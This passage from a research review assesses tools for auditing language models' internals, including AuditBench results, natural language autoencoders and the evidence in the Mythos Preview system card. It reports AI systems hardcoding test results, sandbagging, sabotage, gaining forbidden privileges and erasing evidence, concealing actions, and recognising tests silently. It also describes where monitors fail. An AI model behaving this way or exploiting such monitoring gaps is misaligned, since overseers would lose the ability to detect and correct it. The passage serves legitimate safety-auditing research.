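| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
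| Predicting the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall on any group of models.

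SAEs did help in individual cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use internals.

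More often, the investigator couldn't use what the tools showed it. Some models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. An SAE feature for the input and output format of programming problems was active, but the investigator asked only general questions about code. Steering models toward honesty hurt the investigation, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

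These results depend partly on a fairly small investigator model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. Access to a model's internals may also be more useful when the model is concealing an ability rather than a habit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which the models' answers alone weren't enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

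The benchmark can't measure false alarms, because every target has a planted behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, or the false alarm rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs had also not learned to conceal their sabotage.

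### Planted problems may be too easy to find

All these tests assume that a planted behaviour resembles one that a model might acquire by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a strong reason to doubt this. Nanda was one of the co-authors. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

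average difference at position j = mean of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". Adding the difference back to the activations made the model write text that resembled its training documents. An AI agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

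The likely cause is that the training examples all share a topic. If they all concern cakes, a constant push toward cakes improves the model's predictions on every example, so nothing in training confines the push to prompts about baking. The same push worsens predictions on unrelated text, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing such text into the training data mostly removed the push. In some cases, the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. Their evidence covers 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

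*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the choice of training method matters. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models using seven training methods and two base models. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Otherwise, the quirk might have been easier to find in some models simply because they showed it more often.

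The versions still differed greatly in how easily tools could detect the quirk from internals. The tools included activation oracles, steering, and the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to read likely words from a model's earlier layers more accurately. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect. However, models were often harder to read when the researchers worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage instead of adding it at the end. Fresh models that learned the quirk from another model's answers were usually much harder still to read. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

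These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the exact scores are weak evidence about a frontier model. But a frontier model's real dispositions would come from ordinary training, which is more like the training of the less readable versions, so high detection rates on standard test models likely overstate how well auditing would work on a frontier model.

A test model can also be too hard to audit because it shows too little of the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen model, by at least 20 percentage points even at the low end of the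 margin of error. Seven models passed. If an auditor missed the behaviour in one of the other six, the model may have shown too little of it to detect.

### Translating activations into sentences

SAE features and attribution graphs need much interpretation, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges, and long transcripts need even more. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Anthropic's researchers typically use circuit analysis only after someone has found worrying behaviour. They start with a transcript of that behaviour and pick out important features, which they can then monitor elsewhere or build an attribution graph around.

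Der and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before applying an SAE. In one example, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE mostly found features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version found one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they described, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features.

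Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first turns an activation h into a written description z. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

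‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description earns a better score if it lets the second model reproduce the numbers more accurately. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for this stage.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. It checked these findings with other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two further uses. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method's descriptions mentioned a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output did. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence, the descriptions referred to avoiding detection.

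The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, however. In a hypothetical example, an activation mostly encodes that a nurse is asking about insulin, and only slightly encodes that the model suspects it is being tested. A description that is right about the nurse and the insulin will produce a good reconstruction even if it is wrong about the suspicion, which is what an auditor would want to know about.

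*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this weakness. A scoring model based on reconstruction error ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the true account above a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, little better than chance. An explanation can therefore clearly match a particular conversation and still be wrong about the model's internal state.

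*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims about the input doesn't fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding a short final stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text the model had read, and nobody has a comparable way to check claims about the model's motives.

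Their other tests, on Qwen3-8B, gave mixed results. The descriptions helped reveal things the model had apparently picked up but couldn't report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen almost always answered more accurately from a few descriptions than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this benefit may shrink in stronger models.

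In a test closer to an investigation, Qwen saw 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge used the descriptions to decide whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method improved it much. The researchers cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor can find this out more reliably by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, as DeepMind did when it investigated Gemini's response to shutdown.

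### Gaps in the Mythos Preview evidence

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains some of the most detailed evidence from a model's internals that a laboratory has published about misbehaviour. The evidence comes from SAE features, written descriptions of activations, and vectors for 171 human emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the gaps between these analyses leave the main interpretation unsettled.

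In one set of episodes, a vector for desperation became more active while the model was failing at a task and less active once it found a way to cheat. In another set, where the model took destructive actions, vectors for positive emotions made such actions more frequent and vectors for negative ones made them rarer, so calming the model might not make it safer. For the two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, the card reports only SAE features and written descriptions, with no emotion vectors.

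Peiris suggests that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. People describe running out of options in the language of desperation, so a direction for "no way forward" would look like a direction for desperation. The concealment episodes might involve a situation that none of the 171 vectors captures, and a monitor built on emotions would then miss them. She proposes applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes and the SAE features to the cheating episodes. Anthropic may already have these results.

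In one published measurement relevant to her argument, the SAE feature for unsafe and risky code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with its nearest emotion vectors. Any one of those vectors therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The card gives no equivalent figure for the features linked to concealment.

Her own explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any behaviour could count as the model doing what suits its situation unless someone specifies the situations beforehand. The proposed comparison could show that emotion vectors miss something important, but not that situations are the right description of what they miss. Even so, outside readers can't tell whether the emotion vectors would have given any warning of the concealment, arguably the most worrying behaviour in the card.

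### What an audit rule could ask for

Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 card that audits that use a model's internals become a standard part of pre-release safety testing for frontier models. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes a related view in its title.

How much an auditor needs access to a model's internals depends on what a rule asks the auditor to establish. An auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised needs records and staff interviews, and may not need the internals at all. When an auditor is looking for a hidden dangerous disposition, behavioural tests face the problem seen with Sonnet 4.5. Requiring access to internals wouldn't solve this, because the tools that use them have no established error rates on naturally occurring problems and sometimes made AuditBench's investigator less successful.

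A narrower, more easily met rule would require developers that publish internal evidence to apply every tool they rely on to every serious episode they report, including episodes where a tool found nothing. Auditors could then see where the tools disagree and start to count how often each one misses a known problem.
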